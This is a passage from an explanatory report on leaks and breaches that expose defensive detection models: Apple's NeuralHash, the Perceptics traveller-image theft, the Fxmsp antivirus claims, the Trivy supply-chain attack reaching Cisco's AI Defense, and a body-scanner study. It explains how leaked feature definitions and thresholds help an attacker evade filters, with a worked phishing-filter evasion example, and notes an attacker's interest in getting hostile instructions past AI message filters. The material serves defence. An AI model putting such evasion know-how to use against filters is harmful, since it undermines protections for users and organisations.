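| Secret hash confirms NeuralHash's matches, as Apple planned | 100% | 0.9% |
| Secret hash checks every photo on the server | 10% | 1% |

On these figures, a secret server check works better alone than with a public check in front of it. The public check, on the device, causes some matches to be missed. But without it, Apple would have to be able to read every photo, which the system was designed to avoid for privacy reasons. Educated Guesswork adds that people could escape the system more easily by turning off iCloud Photos, so Apple designed it on the assumption that nobody would seriously try to evade it.

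### Keeping the second check secret

A hash function kept on a server can also leak. PhotoDNA is the perceptual hash that NCMEC, the main US clearing house for reports of child abuse images, uses to detect such images. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, yet Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it using leaked code. They could not see its inner workings, but anyone who can run a hash privately can test pictures against it.

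If the second hash had leaked, Apple could have replaced it without updating anyone's phone, but the child-safety organisations would have had to compute new codes from the original images. Replacing NeuralHash would also have required new codes, along with a software update for every device. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that moving a database from one hash to another may not always be possible.

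Secrecy also makes the server harder to audit. Educated Guesswork points out that Apple could use the second hash to filter matches against a different list for each country. Outsiders who inspected only the phones would see the same software and list everywhere.

Strengthening the device check might reduce both failures. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) claims that adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, makes both attacks extremely difficult even for someone who has the weights. Struppek and colleagues thought only that it might help, and doubted neural networks would ever be fully robust. The PDFrate experiments also give reason for caution, because training on one attack left that detector weak against another.

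*Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes making existing hashes harder to evade without retraining them. The change caused no false matches for NeuralHash in a sample of unrelated image pairs, but an attacker who knows about the defence can still design pictures against it.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

Critics raised privacy objections before NeuralHash was extracted. On 10 August, about a week before Ygvar's publication, Schneier (2021) collected criticism of Apple's plan, including an open letter to the company, in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*. The Independent reported that critics feared governments would make Apple search for other material, such as political pictures on phones in authoritarian countries. Apple promised to refuse. This concern did not depend on a flaw in NeuralHash, because even a perfectly accurate detector could be used to search for political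 pictures.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. *Apple details reasons to abandon CSAM-scanning tool, more controversy ensues* (Newman, 2023) attributes the pause to concerns from digital rights groups and researchers that others would abuse the tool and compromise users' privacy. The extraction may have added to the pressure, but it would be wrong to say it ended the plan.

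In August 2023 Apple explained its decision to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple could not build the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users", according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that he was specifically concerned about bulk surveillance, demands to search encrypted messages and new openings for data thieves. These concerns would have applied even if nobody had extracted the network.

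Struppek and colleagues also used the extracted model to test whether a NeuralHash code reveals anything about its photo. They trained a classifier to guess which of 85 categories a photo belonged to from its code alone. It was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. One code reveals little, but a large collection from one person could suggest what that person photographs. Apple's design would have kept the codes encrypted until an account passed the threshold.

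### NeuralHash after the plan

According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple left NeuralHash on its devices without disclosing its current use. The version on Macs changed around the end of 2023, a year after Apple had dropped the plan. The two researchers could run the new version, but nobody had yet worked out its internal design.

They also found failures that occurred without an attacker. Among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, there were 12 collisions between different pictures, the first after about 70,000 photos, but there were none in a set of photos without people. These results are hard to compare with Apple's 3 false matches in 100 million, because the researchers compared every photo with every other, about 20 billion pairs, while Apple compared photos with a fixed list.

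Missed matches were much more common. Among at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the unblurred set, about 65% did not get the same code as their counterpart. Accepting near matches would lower that figure but produce more false matches. The researchers did not have access to abuse images, so the rates on Apple's intended list could differ. Apple reproduced their results and told them it was looking into solutions.

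## Traveller images copied by the subcontractor Perceptics (2018–2019)

Hackers who broke into Perceptics, a maker of licence-plate readers in Knoxville, Tennessee, got pictures of travellers' faces. The pictures belonged to the US government, which did not know that Perceptics had them. As far as anyone has reported, the hackers did not get a face-recognition model. This differs from the NeuralHash case, in which a developer got the model's weights from Apple's devices but none of its training data. The main account is *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG).

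### Copying during maintenance visits

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) confirms travellers' identities with an online service that compares a new photo with earlier ones, such as passport pictures. In 2018, CBP began a pilot at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas to test whether cameras could photograph volunteers in moving vehicles well enough for the service to match them. CBP hired the technology company Unisys to build the system, and Unisys hired Perceptics to install and support Perceptics' own face-capturing equipment. The cameras sent images to a computer at the crossing, which passed them to a database on CBP's network. CBP used the images to judge photo quality and matching accuracy, not to check anyone's identity.

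Perceptics filed work orders with CBP's help desk on at least three dates: 31 August 2018, 2 November 2018 and 31 January 2019. The orders were for routine jobs, such as replacing lenses and switching cameras to monochrome. CBP and Unisys approved the work, but none of the orders allowed Perceptics to copy images. At least one employee copied images anyway, by plugging an unencrypted hard drive into an open USB port on the computer that held them. The images on the computer were also unencrypted. Perceptics staff took the drive back to Knoxville and uploaded the images to a company server.

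Unisys investigated and found that Perceptics wanted the images to improve performance. Biometric Update's *Breached license plate recognition provider back to work for CBP* cites an unnamed official as saying that the company used them to train a face-recognition algorithm, in violation of its contract. Public collections of faces probably contain few pictures taken through the windscreen of a moving car, so these images would have been useful to Perceptics.

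### The break-in and the ransom demand

Canada's border agency was also a customer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into a privacy breach at a Canada Border Services Agency contractor* (2022), which describes the same breach without naming the contractor, found that the hackers entered through a server that the company had retired without installing its security updates. They accessed the network 199 times over almost three months and reached at least 26 systems.

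In the ransom note described by DHS OIG, the attacker threatened to publish stolen files unless Perceptics paid 20 bitcoin within 72 hours, but Perceptics did not pay. DHS OIG calls the incident a ransomware attack, although that term usually means that malware locks the victim's files.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Hackers first access Perceptics' network, as far as investigators could tell |
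| 13 May | Perceptics receives the ransom demand and tells the FBI |
| 17 May | Perceptics tells Unisys |
| 19 May | Last known access by the hackers |
| 21 May | Canada's border agency learns of the attack |
| 23 May | Stolen files appear on the dark web |
| 24 May | CBP learns of the breach from a news article |

According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the subcontract required Perceptics to report any suspected incident within one hour of discovery. CBP heard about the breach eleven days after the ransom demand and three days after its Canadian counterpart did. Axios' *Subcontractor data breach exposes travelers' U.S. Customs photos* (2019) reports that CBP learned on 31 May that someone had copied its data, so the agency may have needed another week to establish that the breach included its images.

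When CBP announced the breach in June, it said none of the data had turned up on the internet or dark web, according to PBS's *U.S. Customs says travelers' images exposed in cyberattack*. The hacker, who used the name Boris Bullet-Dodger, had already sent Cox, a technology reporter, a link to the files.

### How many images, and how many in public

Published figures for the breach vary widely, partly because some describe what Perceptics had on its network and others describe what the hacker posted.

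| Material | On Perceptics' network | Found in public |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from the Texas pilot | About 184,000 files | At least 19 images |
| US licence plates from earlier work | About 105,000 images | At least 50,000 plate numbers |
| Canadian licence plates | 1,385,198 files, including duplicates | 11,157 files |

CBP found that about 84,000 of the face files were duplicates, which left roughly 100,000 different images. DHS OIG could not independently confirm how many images Perceptics had copied. The Intercept (2019) wrote that the faces and plates of some 100,000 drivers were freely available online. That number is close to CBP's count of different face images on the network, so it may describe what the hackers could have taken rather than what they posted.

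The figure of 50,000 US plate numbers comes from a CNN analysis (2020). Some of those plates may have come from sources other than the 105,000 images that CBP counted. The reported number of files also varies. Sophos describes a list of almost 65,000 files, while DHS OIG says the hacker uploaded more than 9,000 unique ones. Duplicates may explain part of the difference.

Perceptics had obtained the 105,000 US plate images with CBP's permission, during a contract in 2008–2010 and a pilot in 2016, to improve its plate readers. It then kept them longer than the one year allowed.

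Most of the published Canadian files were even older images, from 2008. The hackers found these 10,734 images in a backup of a former employee's computer. That employee had done ground truthing, which means recording the correct answer for each image so that others can check or train a model. The images all came from one crossing in Ontario and showed 3,492 different plates. The other 423 published Canadian files were attachments to internal emails. Because the hackers had hidden some of their activity, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treated all of the nearly 1.4 million files as compromised.

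### What the images could teach an attacker

RAND's experiment suggested that training data mainly saves an attacker the work of collecting substitute data to train a proxy model. The Texas pictures would have saved only part of that work. They show faces as captured by a roadside camera, with any glare, blur and awkward angles. An attacker could use them to adapt a public face-recognition model to those conditions, then test a disguise on it.

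However, the stolen face images had no names or other traveller details attached. Training a network to recognise people normally requires several pictures of each person, labelled to show which belong together. The attacker would also lack the weights and threshold of CBP's matching service, and the earlier photos with which it compares each traveller. It is also unclear whether CBP's model was trained on the Texas images, since CBP collected them to evaluate the pilot.

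The Canadian plate images were better training data. Each file came with the plate's characters and its province or state, the labels needed to train a plate reader. But the published images were eleven years old, and Canada's border agency had signed a contract for updated readers in 2015. The hackers also took system configurations, schematics and installation documents for CBP's plate readers. These might be more useful for getting a vehicle past a reader than the faces would be for fooling the face-matching service.

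None of the accounts reports an evasion attack that used this material. The documented harm was to travellers' privacy. A plate image with a time and a lane number shows that a particular vehicle crossed the border, and Ontario lets the public look up a vehicle's owner from its plate. CBP's privacy staff judged the risk to individuals low, but DHS OIG warned that better face recognition could let others learn more about the people pictured. According to Biometric Update, Perceptics could not notify those people because it could not identify them.

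### Who was to blame

DHS OIG concluded that CBP had not adequately safeguarded the images. Perceptics supplied the equipment, but CBP was responsible for securing it. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) reports that CBP rejected this conclusion. CBP's chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". CBP pointed out that the USB port was inside a locked enclosure, which Perceptics staff entered for maintenance, and that Perceptics had never asked for the data.

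As CBP says, Perceptics knew the rules. Its employees had completed the required security and privacy courses and signed rules of behaviour, and the subcontract included the data-protection clauses from CBP's contract with Unisys. But these measures work only if people follow them. The lock on the enclosure could not stop technicians whose job was to work inside it. CBP had also produced 56 privacy documents for its wider biometric programme, but the port remained open.

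The company's side is less well documented because DHS OIG did not interview Perceptics or Unisys. Perceptics told Unisys that it had downloaded the images, but its spokeswoman denied "any illegal or unethical behavior", according to KXLF (2019). Its staff had received plate images for years to improve the company's plate readers, so they may have seen the face images as no different. That might explain the copying, but CBP had approved the transfer of the plate images and did not know about the face images.

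### Recommendations, fixes and the company's later work

DHS OIG made three recommendations:

- CBP should carry out all the fixes from its own security reviews, including restrictions on USB devices and stronger encryption.
- It should apply the additional controls at every site testing its biometric entry and exit system.
- It should plan regular checks of outside companies' equipment in that programme.

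CBP agreed to all three recommendations but disputed the finding behind them. It had already disabled the USB ports in Texas and, about four months after the breach, reported that it had updated similar equipment to support encryption. It also inspected four airports and a test laboratory. A closer examination of three of these five sites found no stored traveller images, but CBP identified possible weaknesses at all four airports. CBP asked DHS OIG to close the recommendations as complete, but DHS OIG kept them open in September 2020, partly because CBP's plan for checking outside equipment did not seem to cover the biometric programme specifically.

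Reports differ on whether Perceptics kept working for CBP. The government suspended the company from federal contracts in the summer of 2019 and lifted the suspension on 26 September, after Perceptics agreed to new security measures and an independent evaluation at its own expense. Biometric Update reported that Perceptics could continue working with CBP, and repeated this a year later in *CBP biometric pilot data breached from Perceptics winds up on dark web*. But DHS OIG found that Perceptics was no longer working for CBP when the OIG inquiry ended in October 2019, and Nextgov also says that CBP ended the relationship. The most likely explanation is that the agreement made Perceptics eligible for new work but did not give it any. The OIG finding does not cover later years.

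The company did get more work in Canada. The border agency stopped sending it images after the breach, amended the contract in February 2020 and resumed sending images that September. A later CanadaBuys notice, *Licence Plate Reader (LPR) and Radio-Frequency Identification (RFID) Solution*, lists a contract worth about 26 million Canadian dollars with the company that operates as Perceptics. The notice gives lowest price as the selection criterion, though bidders may have had to meet security requirements first.

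### Labelling work at Flock

Perceptics had its own employee label Canadian plates, but many companies send this work to outside contractors. Flock sells cameras that record the plate, colour, make and model of every passing vehicle, and police search the records. In late 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that Flock had accidentally exposed its instructions for the workers who labelled its data and an online panel that tracked their output. Flock had hired workers in the Philippines through the freelance marketplace Upwork to review and classify footage that included people and vehicles in the United States.

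Flock exposed this material itself, so the case is not evidence that its labellers leaked anything. As 404 Media describes it, the material is also much less than a stolen dataset. But labelling instructions can help someone build a proxy model, because they contain the category definitions and the rules for doubtful cases. If workers were instructed to skip badly blurred plates, for example, a reader could guess that the training data contained few of them.

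Labelling is hard to secure because workers have to see the images. The owner can show images in a browser without offering a download, give each worker only a small share, and crop out anything the task does not require. A worker could still photograph the screen, but photographing 100,000 images would take far longer than copying them to a drive.

### Controls on copies

In the Texas case, the contract already prohibited what Perceptics did. Better terms would have mattered more in Canada, where the agency sent the images deliberately. Its contract barred the company from storing personal information permanently, but set no deletion date and had few requirements for protecting the images. Perceptics believed it could keep images for the life of the contract. According to an attached checklist, the contractor would not need access to protected information. The contract also allowed the government's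 purchasing department to visit the company and check its security, but the department never did, even after the breach.

The amended contract requires Perceptics to dispose of images three months after processing them. The agency sent 500 files a month for accuracy checks, along with quarterly batches and images from newly equipped lanes. Under the new limit, Perceptics would hold only about 1,500 of the monthly files at any time. Deletion also has to cover backups and email, because the hackers found the Canadian images they published there. A border agency that relies on the contractor's word cannot tell whether the images have been deleted.

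Canadian contracts seem to have improved since then. In 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined contracts for ArriveCAN, the border agency's pandemic travel app, and found appropriate security clauses in every one that gave access to personal information. It still found shortcomings and, according to Bettio (2026), recommended measures such as limiting contractors' access to what is strictly necessary.

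Encrypting the drive that carried the Texas images to Knoxville would have protected them if someone had lost it on the way, but not from the hackers, who took the files from a server after Perceptics had uploaded them. It would be better for the computer at the crossing to encrypt each image with a public key, while CBP keeps the private key needed to decrypt it on its own network. A technician who copied the stored files could not view them. Someone with full control of the computer could still capture new images before it encrypted them, and engineers would find it harder to diagnose a faulty camera.

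Blocking USB storage would probably have stopped the copying, or at least forced Perceptics to ask for permission. It is cheap, and CBP's own plan left keyboards and mice working. Technicians sometimes need to load software, so the agency would have to lend them an approved drive and check it afterwards. CBP could also have set the computer to delete images once they had reached the central database. This would have left very little to copy, even if USB storage still worked.

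Logging exports means recording who copied which files, when and to what device. The computer should send these records to the agency immediately, so that a technician cannot erase them. Perceptics made its copies over five months, so if CBP had learned of the August download from such a log, it could have prevented those in November and January. After the breach, CBP's list of fixes included software to monitor files and forward logs, though someone must read the logs for them to be useful.

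CBP could also have let Perceptics improve its algorithm on the agency's premises. The company would have brought its training code, run it on CBP's computers and left with the new weights but no pictures. CBP would have had to pay for the machines and supervise the work, and Perceptics might not have wanted to bring its code into a customer's building. The weights would also have needed protection, because neural networks can memorise some of their training examples. But of these controls, only this one would have given Perceptics the improvement it wanted without putting pictures of travellers' faces on its network.

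## Source code stolen from antivirus firms and from Cisco

The hackers who broke into Perceptics found pictures that belonged to its customers, but an intruder at a company that makes defensive models may find the models themselves and the code that prepares their inputs. In 2019 a group called Fxmsp claimed to have broken into three antivirus makers and offered to sell what it had taken. In 2026 attackers reportedly copied source code from Cisco, which makes network and security products, after altering a tool that Cisco got from a supplier.

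### What Fxmsp offered for sale

Fxmsp was a mostly Russian-speaking group that broke into company networks and sold access to them. According to MeriTalk, the group claimed on 24 April 2019 to have breached three large US antivirus companies. AdvIntel, a New York threat-research firm, published an account of the group's offer on 9 May without naming the companies. AdvIntel told SC Media that Fxmsp had claimed a fourth victim on 5 May, which the group never named.

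Reports usually put the price at $300,000 or a little more for source code and network access together. Information Security Buzz says this price was per company and not fixed, and that access to one company could cost as much as $1 million. Fxmsp was still negotiating through intermediaries, so it may have had no firm price.

According to SOC Prime's *Antivirus Vendors Breached by Fxmsp Hacker Group*, the hackers got into the companies' networks through an unnamed vulnerability and then moved around using TeamViewer and AnyDesk, two legitimate remote-control programs. Administrators there used the same programs, so the companies noticed nothing until AdvIntel warned them. This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

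Fxmsp's evidence was a set of screenshots of folders that supposedly held up to 30 terabytes. According to Gizmodo, AdvIntel wrote that the material appeared to concern development documentation, an "artificial intelligence model", web security software and antivirus code. Tech Monitor describes the claimed haul as source code from "antivirus software, AI, and security plugins". Code for an AI component is not the same as a trained model, and screenshots of folders cannot show whether the files inside were weights, training scripts or plans for a future product.

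The claimed size, 30 terabytes, also doesn't show whether the group took any models. Cylance's three matrices would take up about 7 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and 30 terabytes is about four million times as much, so it could include every model the companies had ever trained, or none. Copying that much data out would take about four weeks at a steady 100 megabits per second. That fits the group's claim to have worked on the companies throughout the first quarter of 2019, but a company that monitored its outgoing traffic should have noticed.

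### AdvIntel's assessment and the companies' answers

AdvIntel had "high confidence" that Fxmsp was a credible group, with a history of selling access to real breaches for a total of nearly $1 million. This makes it less likely that Fxmsp invented the whole claim, since a seller with regular customers has a reputation to lose, but the group could still have broken in and exaggerated what it took. Gizmodo, which named Symantec and Trend Micro as two of the alleged victims, had not verified any of the documents and said it was unclear how much of the claim was true, if any.

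Trend Micro confirmed a breach, saying that someone had entered a single test-lab network and taken low-risk debugging information. It said it saw no sign of access to source code or customer data. Symantec said it had no indication that the incident had affected it. The security news site BleepingComputer named McAfee as the third company, and McAfee said it was investigating.

Trend Micro and Fxmsp may have been describing the same files. AdvIntel's caption to one screenshot refers to stolen source code "stored in the debug information". Programmers use debugging information to trace a fault in a finished program to the line of code that caused it, so it often includes the names of files and functions. A seller could advertise such material as source code while its owner considered it low-risk. If the stolen files were of this kind, an attacker could learn something from them about how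 the product is organised, but probably not how its model scores a file.

No public account confirms that Fxmsp had a working model, its weights or its training data, and none describes malware that used such material to get past one of the products. In July 2020 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing Andrey Turchin, a citizen of Kazakhstan, of hacking and selling network access under the name Fxmsp. A grand jury had returned the indictment in December 2018, months before the antivirus offer, so it does not cover the claims about the three companies.

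### How a moved label spread altered code

An attacker who wants a company's source code can also compromise one of its suppliers. Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, looks for known vulnerabilities and wrong settings in software. Many companies run it inside their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes their software. The pipeline holds credentials for fetching private code, using cloud storage and publishing releases, and any tool that runs inside it may be able to read them.

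A team that adds Trivy to its pipeline usually specifies a version, such as "version 2.1". The version name is a label that points to a particular copy of the code on GitHub, and the pipeline fetches that copy each time it runs. The owner of the code can move the label to another copy, and so can anyone who has stolen the owner's credentials. Moving the label doesn't change the users' own files, so users have no reason to suspect that the next run will fetch different code.

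Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers pointed at least 75 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub to altered code in March 2026. Some of these labels were for versions several years old, so cautious teams that had stayed with an old version also got the altered code. The altered component collected credentials, sent them to the attackers and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

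| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a wrong setting in Trivy's automation on GitHub and take a privileged access token |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses this and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March | Attackers move the labels and publish an altered release of Trivy |
| 22 March | Attackers return, publish two more altered releases and make internal Aqua code public |
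| 24 March | Attackers release altered versions of LiteLLM, whose pipeline had run the altered scanner |
| 31 March | BleepingComputer reports a breach at Cisco |

Aqua says it contained the attack of 19 March within about three hours, but tells users to treat the GitHub component as unsafe until 05:40 the next morning, twelve hours after the attack began. Other channels stayed unsafe for longer. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had fetched certain copies of Trivy from its service between 19 and 23 March. These included the copy labelled "latest", which users choose when they don't want to name a version.

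The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua notes that somebody else could have planted the name, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier work. Google's threat researchers also attribute the attack to TeamPCP and describe the group as financially motivated. Nothing suggests that the group chose Trivy to get at defensive models, and credentials from thousands of pipelines are valuable whatever systems they give access to.

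The altered Trivy scanner led to an attack on LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many different language models. According to the security firm CloudSEK, quoted in Cyber Daily, LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying an exact version. The pipeline therefore ran the altered scanner, and two malicious releases of LiteLLM followed.

CloudSEK estimates that the LiteLLM attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure looks too high. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files in an archive of the stolen material, of which 118,829 were records from build machines. CloudSEK may have counted each file as a pipeline. Hudson Rock linked the records to 2,488 business domains, which is close to CloudSEK's count of organisations.

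### What attackers reportedly took from Cisco

Almost everything publicly known about the breach at Cisco comes from BleepingComputer's report of 31 March, which relies on unnamed sources. According to the summary of that report in Mynavi News' *Trivy侵害で開発環境に侵入か Ciscoで認証情報やコード流出の可能性* (2026), the attackers used the altered Trivy component to steal credentials and data from Cisco's build and development environment. The breach affected dozens of devices there and in Cisco's laboratories. The attackers also copied more than 300 code repositories and used stolen keys for unauthorised activity in some of Cisco's Amazon cloud accounts.

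The copied code reportedly included Cisco's AI assistants, unreleased products and AI Defense, which protects companies' AI systems. Some repositories related to customers, including banks and US government agencies. Cisco describes AI Defense in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) as a set of tools that find a company's AI systems, scan their supply chain and test them with automated attacks. The product also filters messages to and from AI applications while they run. This filter is a defensive model, like a mail filter, and an attacker trying to get a hostile instruction past it would want to know how it works.

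Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, calls Cisco the best-known technology company "confirmed as a direct victim" of the Trivy attack. That claim is stronger than the evidence he cites, a report by BleepingComputer. He also notes that Cisco had made no public statement by 8 April. In 2025, a caller tricked a Cisco representative and exported customer contact details, and Cisco published a notice eight days after learning of it. Its silence in April is therefore a little surprising, but it neither confirms nor refutes the report.

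ShinyHunters, an extortion group, then claimed to have the 300 repositories and much other data, including over 3 million customer records. This claim only weakly supports the original report, because the group could have taken the number of repositories from the press. But ShinyHunters had earlier confirmed having access to credentials that TeamPCP stole, so it could plausibly have got into Cisco's systems. It demanded payment by about 3 April and had not published the data by 8 April.

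Some of ShinyHunters' material may also be older. TechNadu's *Alleged Cisco Breach Linked to Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the group attributed the data to three breaches, one of which began with deceptive phone calls. That breach resembles the July 2025 incident. In an October 2025 update on that incident, Cisco (2025) said it had seen no evidence that the intruder got more than the basic profile information already identified.

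In August 2026 Cisco appeared on CloudSEK's list of organisations exposed through LiteLLM. According to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK stressed that being listed does not prove that attackers got into an organisation. The list makes it more plausible that some Cisco credentials leaked in March, but it does not show that anyone used them to copy the code for AI Defense.

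### What source code reveals about a model

A defensive product needs a lot of code around its model, and that code can reveal much of what an attacker wants to know, even when the weights are stored elsewhere.

| Part of the code | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Feature measurement | Which properties of an input the model uses, and how the product defines them |
| Preprocessing | How the product unpacks, shortens or resizes an input before scoring it |
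| Training scripts | The kind of model, what training minimises and where the data came from |
| Settings | Thresholds, and the locations of stored weights and data |
| Automated tests | Sample inputs with the verdicts that the maker expects |
| Exceptions and past versions | Inputs that the product lets through, and faults that the maker has fixed |

An exact feature definition can help an attacker who doesn't have the weights. In the invented mail filter with three features, the first feature is the number of links to newly registered websites. Suppose the attacker has the source code, which defines "newly registered" as less than 30 days old, but not the separate file that contains the weights. The attacker registers two websites, waits a month and sends the original phishing message with both links and all three payment words. Neither link counts any more, so the message scores 0 + 3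 − 0 = 3 and gets through. An attacker who had the weights but not this definition would have removed a link and two payment words to get a score of 4.

The maker can change the feature's definition once it learns of the leak. But the filter learned its weights with the old definition, so the maker would have to recompute the feature for every training message and retrain the filter. Changing a threshold is much quicker, though it changes the number of false alarms for every customer.

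In the PDFrate experiments, knowing the features was enough for most of the reduction in the score, but the attacker had to write software to measure them. An attacker who has the maker's code can build a proxy model that uses exactly the same feature measurements as the real product, which removes one source of error. The attacker still needs examples to train the proxy on, but can collect similar files and label them using a purchased copy of the product.

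Stolen code can also reveal gaps in preprocessing. To save time, a product may pass only part of a long file or message to the model, so the rest cannot affect the score. Until the maker fixes this gap, an attacker can find it by reading the code, without sending any test inputs.

Teams tend to keep the weights of large models in cloud storage rather than in code repositories. GitHub, for example, rejects ordinary files over 100 megabytes, and a language model with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight. But a malware detector the size of Cylance's would easily fit in a repository, and a programmer might put it there so that the build needs one fewer download.

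No published account of the Cisco breach reports that the attackers took weights or training data. If the filters in AI Defense use language models, their weights were probably too large to be stored with the ordinary source files. However, the attackers reportedly had Amazon keys as well as code. Having both could be worse than having either alone, as with the credentials in Clearview AI's open code server, because the code can contain the address of the stored model and the keys may open the storage. It is unknown whether Cisco's keys gave access to a stored model.

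Even an attacker with no interest in the model could search the code for an ordinary software flaw that would let them switch off the product or take over the machine it runs on. Many attackers would prefer this to evasion, since they would not have to alter each hostile input.

### Defences at each step

The attack on Trivy and the reported breach at Cisco needed several steps in a row. A company can interrupt them at different points.

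| Defence | Step that it interrupts |
|---|---|
| Fix each tool to an exact copy | The pipeline fetches the altered code |
| Isolate build machines | The altered tool reads valuable credentials and sends them out |
| Use short-lived credentials | The attackers log in with what they collected |
| Limit and monitor copying | The attackers copy hundreds of repositories |
| Keep weights out of code repositories | The attackers find the model next to the code |

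A team can specify the code it wants by the full cryptographic hash of its contents instead of by a label. Its pipeline then gets the same code even if someone moves the label. Aqua calls this the only reliable protection against moved labels. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making the change.

Aqua says the attackers changed all but one of the labels, and it gives two explanations for the exception. In one passage, it says GitHub's locking feature protected the label. In another, it says the attackers left the label alone because it already pointed to the newest code, which they had used as their starting point. If the second explanation is right, the case is no evidence that locking a release would have stopped them.

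A team that pins a component to one version no longer receives security updates automatically. Somebody has to check each new version and enter its fingerprint. It is also easy to leave a gap, since a pinned component may itself download another program without pinning its version.

Waiting before adopting new releases also helps. Aqua's commercial product uses its own copy of Trivy, which lags behind the public one and changes only after a security review. Aqua says the altered release never reached it. The altered program itself was available for just over three hours on 19 March, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. A delay would also postpone urgent fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

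Trivy needs to read the software it scans, but it does not need permission to publish that software or to read 300 other repositories. A company can run the scan on a temporary machine that has access to one repository and no other credentials, then pass the software to a second machine for publication. Field Effect, a security firm, also recommends restricting the traffic that build and scanning systems can send out. If a scanner can contact only approved addresses, attackers will find it harder to get stolen credentials off the machine, unless they can use an approved service such as GitHub.

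Aqua had gone further with its commercial product, which has its own build system and shares no code repositories, credentials or signing keys with the public project. Aqua says that it and an incident-response firm it hired have found no sign that the attack reached the product. The separation did not protect everything Aqua owned, since the attackers published some of its internal repositories on 22 March. Running two build systems is also expensive, so it makes most sense where a theft would do lasting harm. RAND's graded security levels are meant to help with that judgement.

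Short-lived credentials, which expire within hours, would have made the Trivy team's mistake much less harmful. The team replaced its credentials after the February incident but missed some, and the attackers used the remaining ones 18 days later. Companies that ran the altered tools had similar trouble. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some stolen keys still working almost five months later, although the affected organisation insisted that it had replaced them.

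Expiry does not stop an attacker who acts immediately. An altered scanner can deliver a new set of credentials every time it runs. If 300 repositories average 100 megabytes each, copying them at a gigabit per second takes about four minutes, well within the life of a credential that lasts an hour. Each credential should therefore also be limited to what one job needs, so that a stolen copy opens one repository instead of hundreds.

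Four minutes is too short for a person to read an alert and respond, so the system has to block mass copying automatically. A rule that suspended an account after it copied 20 repositories in an hour would have protected about 280 of the 300, provided the attackers used a single account. Some legitimate jobs, such as backups and company-wide code searches, also copy everything, so the company would have to exempt their accounts and guard them more closely, or attackers would target them first. The theft of the 30 terabytes Fxmsp claimed would have been easier to catch, because moving that much data would have taken days even at high speed.

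A company can store model weights separately from its source code, under credentials that ordinary programmers and test pipelines do not have. The pipeline that assembles the finished product needs the weights, so it should run as few outside tools as possible. Scanning can happen earlier, before the weights are added. An automatic check can also reject model files that someone tries to save in a code repository, including files small enough for GitHub to accept. Storing weights with an outside host moves part of the risk to that host, and in July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, which stores models and data for many owners.

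Separating weights from code would not have kept the definitions and thresholds in the code secret. A company could put the most sensitive settings, such as exceptions and exact thresholds, in the same protected store as the weights. Programmers investigating a false alarm would then have to ask for access to see why the product had raised it.

All these measures depend on a company knowing which outside tools it runs. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research division, recommends keeping an inventory of software libraries, securing build pipelines, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping thorough logs. A company with such an inventory could have searched it for Trivy on the morning of 20 March and begun replacing credentials the same day, instead of first having to search every pipeline while the attackers were already trying the stolen credentials.

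## Airport scanners, cameras and their makers

Someone who wants to study a security scanner can sometimes buy one second-hand. Researchers from three American universities bought a Rapiscan Secure 1000, a model of body scanner that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used at airports from 2009 to 2013, and published their findings in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014).

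The Secure 1000 used X-rays to make a picture through the passenger's clothing, and a human operator rather than a learned detector looked for weapons in it. The findings therefore concern the machine's physics and ordinary software, but the case shows how outsiders can acquire security equipment.

### A body scanner from eBay

The team bought its scanner from an eBay seller, who had acquired it in 2012 at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe. It was unused and came with operating and maintenance manuals and detailed schematics, which helped the team work out how it functioned.

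People without access to the scanner had already used published images and basic physics to suggest ways of hiding weapons and explosives from it, and Mowery and colleagues confirmed several of these ideas. But when the team tried a new method, the hidden object was often visible on the screen at first, and they could hide it reliably only after adjusting the method and scanning again. An attacker without a machine would have had to make those first attempts at a checkpoint. The team concludes that keeping the design secret did little good, but that keeping the machine away from attackers might have helped.

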